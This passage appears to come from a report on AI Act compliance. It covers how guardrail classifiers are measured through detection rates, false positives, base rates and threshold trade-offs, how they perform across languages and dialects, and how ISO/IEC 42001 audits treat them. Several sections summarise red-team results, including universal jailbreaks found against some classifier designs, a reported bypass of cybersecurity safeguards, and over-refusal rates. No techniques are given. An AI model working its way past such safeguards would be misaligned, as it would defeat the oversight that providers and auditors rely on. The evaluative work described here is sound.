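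Paul and Nandy tested the framework on a high-risk advisory chatbot and a lower-risk content generator. It reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations that could have led to penalties, and reduced the audit work by about 75%. The result is encouraging, but the trial covered only two deployments, and comparing the framework with a manual audit cannot detect problems that both missed.

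The paper acknowledges that the software leaves some judgements to people. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness but gives no number, so the provider has to choose a threshold. The framework requires the provider to declare and justify that threshold, then tests whether the system meets it. A provider that declares a low threshold with a plausible explanation might still pass. The framework sets a minimum based on the state of the art, but someone has to choose that minimum too.

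Bias in free text is even harder to check. A chatbot may give women more cautious financial advice than men without writing anything openly discriminatory. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that software cannot check this kind of framing directly. Their framework repeats the same request with a different demographic detail and compares eight measurable features of the answers. It will miss any difference in tone that those features don't capture.

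A provider also can't list every risk before launch, because larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted from smaller ones. The framework's monthly tests for such abilities shorten the delay in finding them but can't remove it. The paper leaves to future work how detailed the logs under Article 12 should be when the same question can produce different answers, and how a provider should explain such answers under Article 13.

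Other researchers focus on the moment when an AI agent acts. Paul and Nandy cite a 2025 proposal by Gaurav and colleagues for a separate layer that intercepts agents' outputs, scores how far to trust them, and intervenes in graduated steps. Kaptein and colleagues (2026) describe runtime rules as fixed functions of an agent's path so far. Such a rule could stop the travel company's tool from sending a rejection before a recruiter has opened the application. Neither approach follows the Act's structure or produces evidence sorted by article, so a provider would still have to show which duty each rule serves.

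## How guardrail performance is measured and what the results show

The AI Act and the Code of Practice call for safeguards that are "appropriate", "adequate" or in line with the "state of the art", and a provider needs evidence that its safeguards meet these standards. To show that a filter is "appropriate" or "adequate", the provider needs to know how much harmful content the filter misses and how many legitimate users it blocks, and to explain why both figures are acceptable for this product. "State of the art" implies a comparison, so the provider also needs to know how other available filters perform on the same test.

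*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such evidence into controls and tests. Controls are procedures and safeguards whose existence an assessor can confirm, such as a way to hand over to a person when the system fails. Tests measure what the system does. For Article 15, the paper lists stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, adversarial testing and a check of calibration, or how well a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 messages a score of 0.9, about 90 of them are harmful. With a poorly calibrated classifier, only 40 might be, and staff who set the threshold at 0.9 would block far more legitimate users than they expect.

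### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. Many papers combine precision (P) and the detection rate (R) into an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is close to 1 only if both are high. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guardrails, also reports the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks aggressively can catch nearly all harmful requests but also block too many harmless ones.

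In an invented example, the travel company's assistant receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The filter catches 950 of these (95%), misses 50, and wrongly blocks 9,990 legitimate requests (1%). Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked requests are harmful, a precision of 8.7%, despite the filter's high detection rate and low false-positive rate.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same effect with a hypothetical 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks but also 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of the interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the interventions are correct, a share known as precision. If only 0.1% are attacks, precision drops to about 8%. Raising it to 47.4% would require cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. Companies rarely know their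 exact base rate, so the paper advises them to report precision for a plausible range of base rates.

The paper also suggests checking only the points where an attack could do the most damage. Suppose 20,000 of the travel company's million requests concern refunds, and these include 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the same filter checks only refund requests, it stops 760 attacks and blocks 192 harmless requests, so about 80% of its blocks are correct. The other 200 harmful requests go unchecked, which may be acceptable if they can do little damage.

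Checking a random sample of the requests that passed is a poor way to count rare misses. In the original example, 50 of the 989,060 requests that passed were misses, or about one in 20,000, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of finding even one. Testers therefore estimate the detection rate by sending known harmful examples to the filter, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of those examples.

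### What happens when the threshold moves

With other invented thresholds, the filter from the example might perform as follows.

| Score needed for a block | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 85% | 0.2% | 150 | 1,998 | 29.8% |

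The best row depends on how much harm a miss would do. The travel company's program code already limits refunds, so the company could reasonably choose the high threshold. A provider whose filter is the last barrier to users getting instructions for a weapon would probably choose the low threshold and accept the complaints.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report the trade-off between false positives and detection for a Polish-language classifier. Its first version was too sensitive to text about crime, so they corrected the threshold for that category. In the smaller of their two models, the false positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. But the detection rate on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, also fell, from 70.2% to 55.7%.

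Some providers block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. After outside researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

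Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries diverted to a less capable model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced these diversions by about 85%. The announcement states that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use biology but gives no detection rate, so an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

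### A developer's test of its own classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its "Constitutional Classifiers" for weapons-related material. It trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first generation increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

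In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a design that needs less computation. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, they ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without acting on them. They also compared four designs by having people try to break each one.

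| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of input and output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.050% |

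Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first generation to 0.05%. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and two of the intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% counts every refused query, harmful or not, so the false positive rate should be no higher than that. At that rate, a million requests would produce at most 500 wrongful blocks, compared with 9,990 in the invented example.

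The evidence on robustness is good but weaker than the number of attempts suggests. The older system clearly did worse than the three newer ones, but testers found only eight weaknesses in those three combined, so the differences between them could easily be chance. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across most questions) against the final system. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks against the two-stage design without the probe, although this took substantial effort. A provider that cites a clean test should therefore say who the testers were, how long they tried and how many attempts they made.

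### Comparisons between guardrails

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models from several providers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it got fewer than half of the new prompts right, scoring 57.2 percentage points lower on them than on the public ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had lower overall accuracy but scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

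The paper offers two explanations. The public prompts are openly harmful and easy to match to a pattern, while the new ones require an understanding of context. Some models may also have seen the public prompts in training. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents its own detector, reports a more extreme case. A competing detector scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts that none of the tested models had seen, meaning it correctly flagged none of the harmful ones. Part of the drop might come from a mismatch between the detector and the test, if its makers designed it to catch planted commands and the new prompts were plain harmful requests, but a customer would be just as unprotected.

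Users can also have very different experiences with two filters whose F1 scores are nearly the same. *Exstill* (2026) compares the guard model Polyglot-DC2-Guard with four public ones on 72,229 test items in six languages, including French, Spanish, Portuguese and German. Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of the strongest competitor and flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half that competitor's rate. Three of the competitors flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The fourth, Meta's Llama Guard 4, flagged only 6.8%, but its F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points lower. This is again a developer's test of its own product, though it used the same items for every model.

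False alarms do more harm when an AI agent has to complete a task in several steps, since one wrongful block can end the whole task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this for agents that act in a physical setting. One agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.20% with the guardrail that interfered least, and 45.15% with one that checked the agent's plans and raised false alarms 26.76% of the time. Giving that last guardrail the camera image as well reduced its false alarms to 18.12% but made it easier for attacks to get through. Nearly all the guardrails also slowed the agent down.

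### Uneven results across languages and dialects

A provider that sells across the EU needs test results in other languages as well as English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that strong English scores do not establish how a filter will perform in other languages, even if the model understands them. Its developers therefore tested each major training version on about 29,000 examples in 17 languages, including Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Polish, and tracked how far scores in other languages fell below those in English.

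Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. The test cases paired hateful statements with harmless ones that look similar, for example because they share a swear word. The paper measured how reliably each system ranked the hateful statements higher, and compared this with the accuracy of an individual native speaker. The systems fell short of that accuracy in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company with an interest in showing that existing tools are weak,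 but the tests are public, so others can repeat them.

One finding is that a provider could make its worst result look like its best if its fairness report gives only false positive rates by language. A filter that barely understands a language may flag almost nothing in it, so speakers of that language have few messages wrongly blocked but also almost no protection.

Filters built for one language can do much better in that language than multilingual ones. For *Bielik Guard*, more than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts. On real user prompts, 77.65% of the small model's flags were correct, compared with 31.55% for an older Polish classifier of the same size. The figure for Llama Guard 3 1B, a multilingual model, was only 7.82%, close to that in the invented example. Wróbel and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, but the large difference suggests that a provider with many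 Polish customers should at least test a Polish filter before calling a multilingual one state of the art.

Dialects cause similar problems within a language. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five English dialects. An open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts, but it detected only 30.01% of the toxic prompts in standard English and about 25% of the same prompts in Jamaican English. In a smaller test, it also missed more harmful content in Bavarian than in standard German.

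Kim and colleagues translated the dialect prompts back and found that their meaning had survived. This does not show that real speakers write that way, so the exact figures may not hold for live traffic. Encouragingly, the gap disappeared when they retrained the open-source filter with equal numbers of examples from each variety.

### When a wrongful block becomes a legal problem

Wrongful blocks lower the accuracy that Article 15 requires of a high-risk system. They can also discriminate, and an average can hide this. Suppose the travel company's ranking tool receives 10,000 genuine applications, 9,000 from native speakers and 1,000 from people writing in a second language. The filter wrongly holds 45 of the first group and 55 of the second. The overall false positive rate is 1%, which may well be the company's target, but the rate is 0.5% for the first group and 5.5% for the second. Applicants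 in the second group are eleven times as likely to lose their chance because of a mistake. Since language is closely connected with ethnic origin, a court could regard this as indirect discrimination, even though nobody at the company intended it and the filter received no information about origin.

Before drawing that conclusion, the company should check whether its test includes the same kinds of statements for every group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. But 8 of the 13 wrong flags involved reclaimed slurs, words that members of a group use among themselves, which the test included for only some groups. When the wording was identical for every group, the differences in false positives nearly vanished, but the classifiers still missed more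 hate against some groups than others.

The paper attributes the first result largely to the test's design, which is fair as a point about measurement, but that explanation doesn't help someone whose ordinary way of speaking gets them blocked. A provider should compare groups both on identical sentences, to see how the filter reacts to identity itself, and on samples of what people in each group write.

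### Why a benchmark score may not hold in a particular deployment

The mix of requests in a benchmark is usually artificial. For *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,684 cases based on the AI Act, one prohibited and one permitted for each legal rule they used. An even split is sensible for comparing models, but far fewer than half of a company's real requests are illegal. The filter from the invented example would have a precision of 99% on a balanced set, but its precision on the example's million requests is below 9%, with the same detection and false positive rates.

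The false positive rate can change too. Benchmarks often contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because easy ones would not distinguish good filters from bad ones. This probably explains much of the difference between the 9.8% in *Exstill* and the 0.63% on real Polish prompts, and buyers shouldn't compare two such figures directly. Benchmarks understate the rate in other deployments, such as a chatbot for a hospital or a criminal law firm, which receives far more alarming but legitimate questions than an average test set contains.

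Each benchmark also has its own definition of harm, so a high score for detecting hate speech and weapons content does not show that a filter catches refund fraud.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often a guardrail fails. Even if a filter catches all 300 harmful examples in a test, the tester can be only about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar requests. This estimate does not cover requests unlike those in the test, which attackers look for.

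According to *Poly-Guard*, many commercial services, such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, return a decision without an explicit score. Without scores, the travel company can measure how the service performs at its current setting, but it cannot work out in detail what another threshold would do or check the calibration.

Filters also interact with other components, so members of the Frontier Model Forum test safeguards both individually and together. Individual testing makes it easier to find the weak component, while combined testing can reveal failures that appear only when components interact. In the travel company's case, an input check might work perfectly alone but receive only the first half of a long email because another component shortens it.

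### Why results age

A test result applies only to the versions of the filter and the model that were tested. This is most obvious for linear probes, because they read the model's internal activations, which change when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a way to check for this. The tester keeps the probe and its threshold fixed, runs the same harmless examples before and after the update, and divides the new false positive rate by the old one. The paper counts a probe as damaged if the rate has at least doubled, so that it blocks too much, or has fallen by at least half. The tester also measures the detection rate at the same threshold, because a fall in false positives usually means that scores have dropped in general and that the probe now lets more harm through as well.

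Filters outside the model can become outdated in the same way. If a new model writes longer answers or phrases refusals differently, an output filter with a threshold chosen for the old model may make more mistakes, even though the filter itself hasn't changed.

User requests also change. The travel company might open a Portuguese website, or a volcanic eruption might cause thousands of angry but genuine refund requests in one week. Published jailbreaks spread quickly, so the detection rate can fall even if the company changes nothing. It makes sense to repeat the main tests whenever the company updates the model or the filter or enters a new market, and at fixed intervals in between. Each result should include the date and the version numbers of the model and the filter, so that it is clear later which system was tested.

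### Does any EU text set a number?

No EU law, code or published standard sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate for guardrails, and neither do international standards. Buscemi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes without specifying how to verify compliance with the AI Act. The European standards on accuracy and robustness may eventually prescribe measurement methods, but a single threshold for all systems seems unlikely, because a rate that is acceptable for a travel assistant could be unsafe for a medical device.

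In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose rating systems from 0 to 4 in eight areas, with a margin of uncertainty for every score. They do not combine the areas into one grade, which could hide a serious weakness. A few results override the normal rating. If at least 40% of a benchmark is contaminated, meaning that the model may already know the test items, the benchmark does not count. If an agent takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety rating is 0. These limits have no legal force, and the second is lenient, since an agent that paid out 19% of fraudulent refund requests would stay just below it. Raza and colleagues call testing the framework in real deployments an essential next step.

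A provider can defend its threshold more easily if it derives it from the harm it is trying to prevent. If the travel company expects 1,000 fraudulent refund requests a year and can tolerate 20 successful ones, its controls together have to stop at least 98%. An authority may disagree with the limit of 20, but it can see where the 98% came from and check whether the test results show that the controls reach it.

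## How a guardrail becomes an audited control under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide which AI risks it can accept, choose controls for the others, and keep checking that the controls work. A guardrail can be one of these controls. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a draft European edition that reproduces the international text, defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". According to a note to the definition, a control may not always have the intended effect. A filter that misses half of all attacks is therefore still a control, and the organisation has to find that weakness through its own checks.

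The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's quality and information security standards use the same structure, so a company already certified for information security can add AI to its existing audits and review meetings.

### Scope, roles and policy (clauses 4 and 5)

Under clause 4, an organisation works out which laws, contracts and expectations affect its use of AI. It also determines its role for each AI system and sets the scope of the management system.

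The standard's role names do not match those in the AI Act. CEN's text lists "AI deployers" among AI producers, next to developers and testers, whereas a deployer under the Act is a professional user. A company that copies its role from one set of documents into the other could get its legal duties wrong.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The travel company's policy might state that its assistant must never show one customer's data to another. Top management also decides who ensures that the management system meets the standard and who reports on its performance.

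### From a risk to a filter (clause 6)

Suppose the travel company lets people ask about bookings without logging in, because many of them booked by telephone. Someone could trick the assistant into revealing another passenger's itinerary. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, and the company decides to tolerate at most five such disclosures a year.

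Under clause 6.1.2, the company assesses the possible consequences of a risk for the organisation, individuals and society and, where applicable, realistically estimates its likelihood. It then compares the result with its criteria. The company expects 400 attempts a year and estimates that 100 would succeed without a new control, so it has to act. Its method must give consistent and comparable results when staff repeat the assessment, so a manager's annual guess is not enough.

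Under Clause 6.1.3, the company could require everyone to log in, stop answering questions about bookings, or add a guardrail that blocks personal details in outputs unless the customer has proved their identity. The options chosen must be "appropriate", but the standard sets no order of preference like the one in Article 9 of the Act. The company may therefore choose the guardrail for convenience, although for a high-risk system it would still have to follow the Act's order.

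The company chooses the output check and sets a target of stopping 97% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, which would leave three disclosures a year. Designated management must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, so a named manager has agreed in advance to those three disclosures.

Clause 6.1.4 requires every organisation to have a process for assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and society. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes this assessment as necessary for systems with a high potential impact, but the clause does not limit the requirement to them. The impact assessment can change the result of the risk assessment. A leaked itinerary may require only an apology and a voucher from the company, but it could put a passenger in danger if a violent former partner obtains it. Once the company considers that danger, five disclosures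 a year looks far too many, and mandatory login looks much more attractive.

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to assess the impacts of AI systems and how to document the assessments, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts general risk management guidance to AI.

### The statement of applicability and the Annex A controls

The company next compares its chosen controls with the list in Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. By Dhiman's count, Annex A has 38 controls under nine objectives, and none of them is an output filter. The company can add the filter as a separate control or treat it as a way of carrying out a listed one. Adding it separately is better, because auditors can then see it and ask for its records.

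The statement of applicability lists all the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. An organisation can exclude an Annex A control if, for instance, its risk assessment shows no need for it. A company that never trains a model might exclude some controls on training data, but it could hardly justify excluding those on suppliers.

The following controls are the most relevant to a guardrail. The last column shows what the travel company might record for its output check.

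| Annex A control | What it asks for | Example for the output check |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | Define and allocate roles for AI | A named owner and a deputy |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Document how to test the system and the criteria for using those tests | 2,000 test conversations; a target of 97% |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Document what ongoing operation needs, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates | Weekly figures; a new test after every model update |
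| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Time, filter version and decision for each reply |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Set quality requirements for the data used to develop and operate the system | Test conversations in every language on the website |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Plan how to inform users about incidents | A deadline and a contact person for telling customers |
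| A.10.3 Suppliers | Ensure that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI | Notice before the supplier changes the model |

According to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*, the control on event logs mainly helps staff trace whether a system works as intended and detect when it performs outside its intended operating conditions. For example, an unexpected jump in blocked replies on the Portuguese website could be a sign that the system is operating outside those conditions.

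Operation and monitoring also includes retiring a control. A crosswalk by NIST, the US standards institute, links this part of a late draft of the standard to the safe retirement of AI systems. If the travel company replaces its output check, it should plan the change so that no replies go unchecked during the switch.

Annex B gives guidance on how to carry out each control. The annex is formally part of the standard's requirements, but most of its sentences use "should", as the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Implementation of 42001* point out. The company has to consider the guidance but may choose a different solution.

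Clause 6.2 then requires a plan for each AI objective. The organisation records what it will do, what resources it needs, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the result. For the output check, the 97% target therefore needs a deadline, a budget and a responsible person as well as a test method.

### Running, checking and correcting the filter (clauses 8 to 10)

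Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and verifies that the risk treatment works. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes a significant change. It also has to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones.

Clause 9 requires the organisation to measure performance, using methods and times chosen in advance. It also requires internal audits by people who can be objective, so the engineer who built the output check should not audit it. These audits do not have to cover every filter each time, but the audit programme must take account of how important each process is and what earlier audits found. Top management then reviews the measurement and audit results and decides what to change.

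Suppose the supplier updates the language model in March. The new model writes dates and names in a different format, and the output check now stops only 91% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. At that rate, nine disclosures a year would get through, above the limit of five.

Clause 10 separates the immediate repair from corrective action, which removes the cause so that the problem does not recur. The company can make the immediate repair the same afternoon by going back to the old model. It then finds that the supplier had emailed the purchasing department about the update, but the department never told the filter's owner. The corrective action is to stop any model update from going live until the owner has signed off a new test. The company must also look for similar problems elsewhere, for instance in its input classifier, and later check that the new procedure works.

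Missing a target is not automatically a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unmet requirement. If the owner noticed the drop to 91% and dealt with it, the management system worked as it should. If company rules required a test after every update and nobody ran it, the missed test is a nonconformity even if the filter still stops 99%.

### No prescribed guardrail and no error rate

ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a particular guardrail or error rate. A competitor of the travel company could face the same risk, choose a target of 80% and accept 20 disclosures a year. An auditor could ask how this fits the competitor's policy, its impact assessment and data protection law. If the competitor's reasoning is consistent, both companies can get the same certificate.

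The ISO/IEC 42001 controls for an AI system's life cycle put requirements on the process "but leave many details undefined", according to the University of Edinburgh. This is partly deliberate, since the standard is for organisations of any size or type.

Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, proposes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security fill in some of these details. It would write its own version of the standard with more concrete technical controls and add four modules to its security catalogue, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. Pötsch also notes that the ISO standards do not clearly define where information security management ends and AI management begins. A filter against prompt injection falls under both, so a company with both systems should give it one owner and one set of records. Otherwise, two teams may each assume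 that the other is testing it.

### What certification bodies have to show

A company may follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, which sends auditors. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for these bodies. An accreditation body can check whether a certification body meets them. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of these requirements next to the general rules for certifying management systems. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation, so a buyer can check the certificate for an accreditation body's name.

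To avoid conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. If the auditors find the travel company's output check inadequate, they can report the problem but cannot recommend a particular replacement filter.

Auditors need at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year with AI systems. They also need at least 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems and recent experience of auditing other management systems. The audit team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and how organisations implement them. If there are signs of an incident that seriously harmed people, the team must also be able to trace them back to the responsible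 part of the management system.

These requirements are reasonable for judging a management process but modest for judging whether a classifier can withstand a determined attacker, a specialised skill that one year of work with AI may not teach. Team leaders normally need experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three audits under the information security standard can count instead until the end of 2027 at the latest.

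Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors cannot do their job without that information, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The travel company could face this problem if its supplier refuses to disclose test results for a hosted filter. The company might have to show its own tests of that filter instead.

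### The two audit stages and the visits that follow

LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification body's guide for clients, says the first stage of an audit usually takes two days. Auditors read the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits, and interview top management. They check whether the chosen controls address the risks the company identified. The second stage goes ahead only after someone else at LRQA has reviewed the results.

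In the second stage, the auditors examine whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must already have completed at least one internal audit and one management review, so it cannot get a certificate right after writing its policies. For the output check, auditors might ask the owner to show the latest test, explain a missed target and find the record of a particular model update.

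LRQA grades its findings as major or minor. A major nonconformity means that part of the management system is missing or has failed, or that the evidence raises significant doubt about whether the company can meet its objectives or legal requirements. If the statement of applicability lists the output check but engineers switched it off months ago without telling anyone, the finding could well be major. One late test report would probably be minor. A major finding delays the certificate until the company has taken corrective action and the auditors have checked it. A minor finding requires only a plan for corrective action at first.

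A certificate normally lasts three years. NABCB's checklist requires a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must be within 12 months of the decision to certify. LRQA normally visits every six months. Even between six-monthly visits, a model supplier may release several updates, so the company's own tests have to catch most problems.

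The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases the length of an audit first on how many people work on the AI life cycle, and the certification body then adjusts it for other factors. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* recommends converting part-time AI work into full-time posts, so four engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on the assistant count as one person. It also warns against underestimating outside vendors and consultants. The travel company buys its model and most of its filters, so it may start from a low headcount even though its assistant answers a million requests.

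### What auditors sample

Auditors do not have time to inspect every record. Suppose the travel company made 40 changes to its assistant in a year and skipped the required filter test for four of them. An auditor who picks five changes at random has about a 57% chance of seeing none of those four. LRQA tells its clients that finding no problems in an area does not prove there are none, because auditing relies on samples.

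The audit can include some direct testing. LRQA mentions functional tests on a representative sample of controls that affect product or service quality, taking into account the number of AI products or users. An auditor might therefore ask the assistant for a stranger's itinerary and see whether the output check blocks the reply. Ten blocked requests would show that the check is running but reveal little about its error rate, because a check that stops 91% of attempts would still block all ten about 39% of the time.

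The auditor depends on the company's own tests to learn how often the filter fails. A good auditor will ask where the test conversations came from, whether they include recently published attacks, and who decided that 2,000 was enough. These questions are within the auditor's remit because the audit's objectives under ISO/IEC 42006 include determining whether the management system is effective and whether the client has identified the necessary controls. But under the general rules that NABCB reproduces, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

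### How a narrow scope can leave a product out

Organisations choose the boundaries of their own management systems. The travel company could certify only its customer assistant and leave out a pricing model that its finance department runs. It could even certify a single division. CEN's text then defines the "organization" as only the part within the scope and "top management" as the people who run that part, so the group's chief executive might never have read the AI policy.

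ISO/IEC 42006 limits how narrowly a company can define the scope of its certification. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If an AI assistant relies on a database that another division runs, the risk assessment has to cover that connection. These rules make it hard for a company to leave out an awkward part of a certified product, but it can still exclude a whole product.

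The certificate must name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services. Clients may not imply that it covers activities outside its scope. The travel company could write on its website that its management system for the assistant is certified, but not that the assistant is "ISO-certified AI". Anyone can normally ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is.

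The certificate does not list the controls, so a buyer who wants to know about a particular guardrail also needs the statement of applicability. Under the standard, the company has to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it may withhold the statement or send a shortened version.

Large AI companies have announced certificates that vary in scope. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Microsoft's March 2025 announcement covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025, and did not limit the announcement to named products. These scopes may have changed since.

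Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock, but not how a bank sets the thresholds of its Bedrock filters or whether the bank's staff read the logs. The bank would need to cover both in its own management system.

### Does certification make guardrails better?

The best argument for certification is that guardrails need upkeep, and in a busy company, retesting them after a model update may be nobody's job. A certified company has to name an owner, keep records and explain missed targets to an outside auditor every year. It could also lose customers if it loses the certificate.

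ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and related professions, also argues for using the standard to organise compliance with the AI Act. It suggests linking each obligation to a test and a piece of evidence. It proposes a schedule, not taken from ISO/IEC 42001, that includes quarterly risk reviews and keeping logs for 180 to 365 days, depending on the risk. ISACA warns that policies often fail in audits when no working reviews or measurements support them.

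The main objection is that the certificate covers management, while customers want to know about safety. Dhiman notes that the standard leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are unacceptable. The company sets its own risk criteria, chooses the target for its filter, runs most of the tests and pays the certification body. Each step gives it an opportunity to make certification easier, and an auditor who samples records for a few days will not always notice.

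Research on older standards gives both sides some support. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Companies that choose to adopt a standard may already be better run, and matching can only partly correct for this. The result suggests that a management system can help a business considerably without making it much safer.

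*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The experiment changed the auditors' incentives, for example by assigning them to factories at random and paying them from a central fund. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

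ISO/IEC 42006 bans auditors from consulting for their clients but leaves the usual payment arrangement in place, so the Gujarat result is a reason for caution. The comparison is not exact, because the Gujarat auditors measured emissions against a legal limit, while AI auditors mostly examine processes. The experiment also shows that audits can change what companies do if auditors have good reasons to report accurately.

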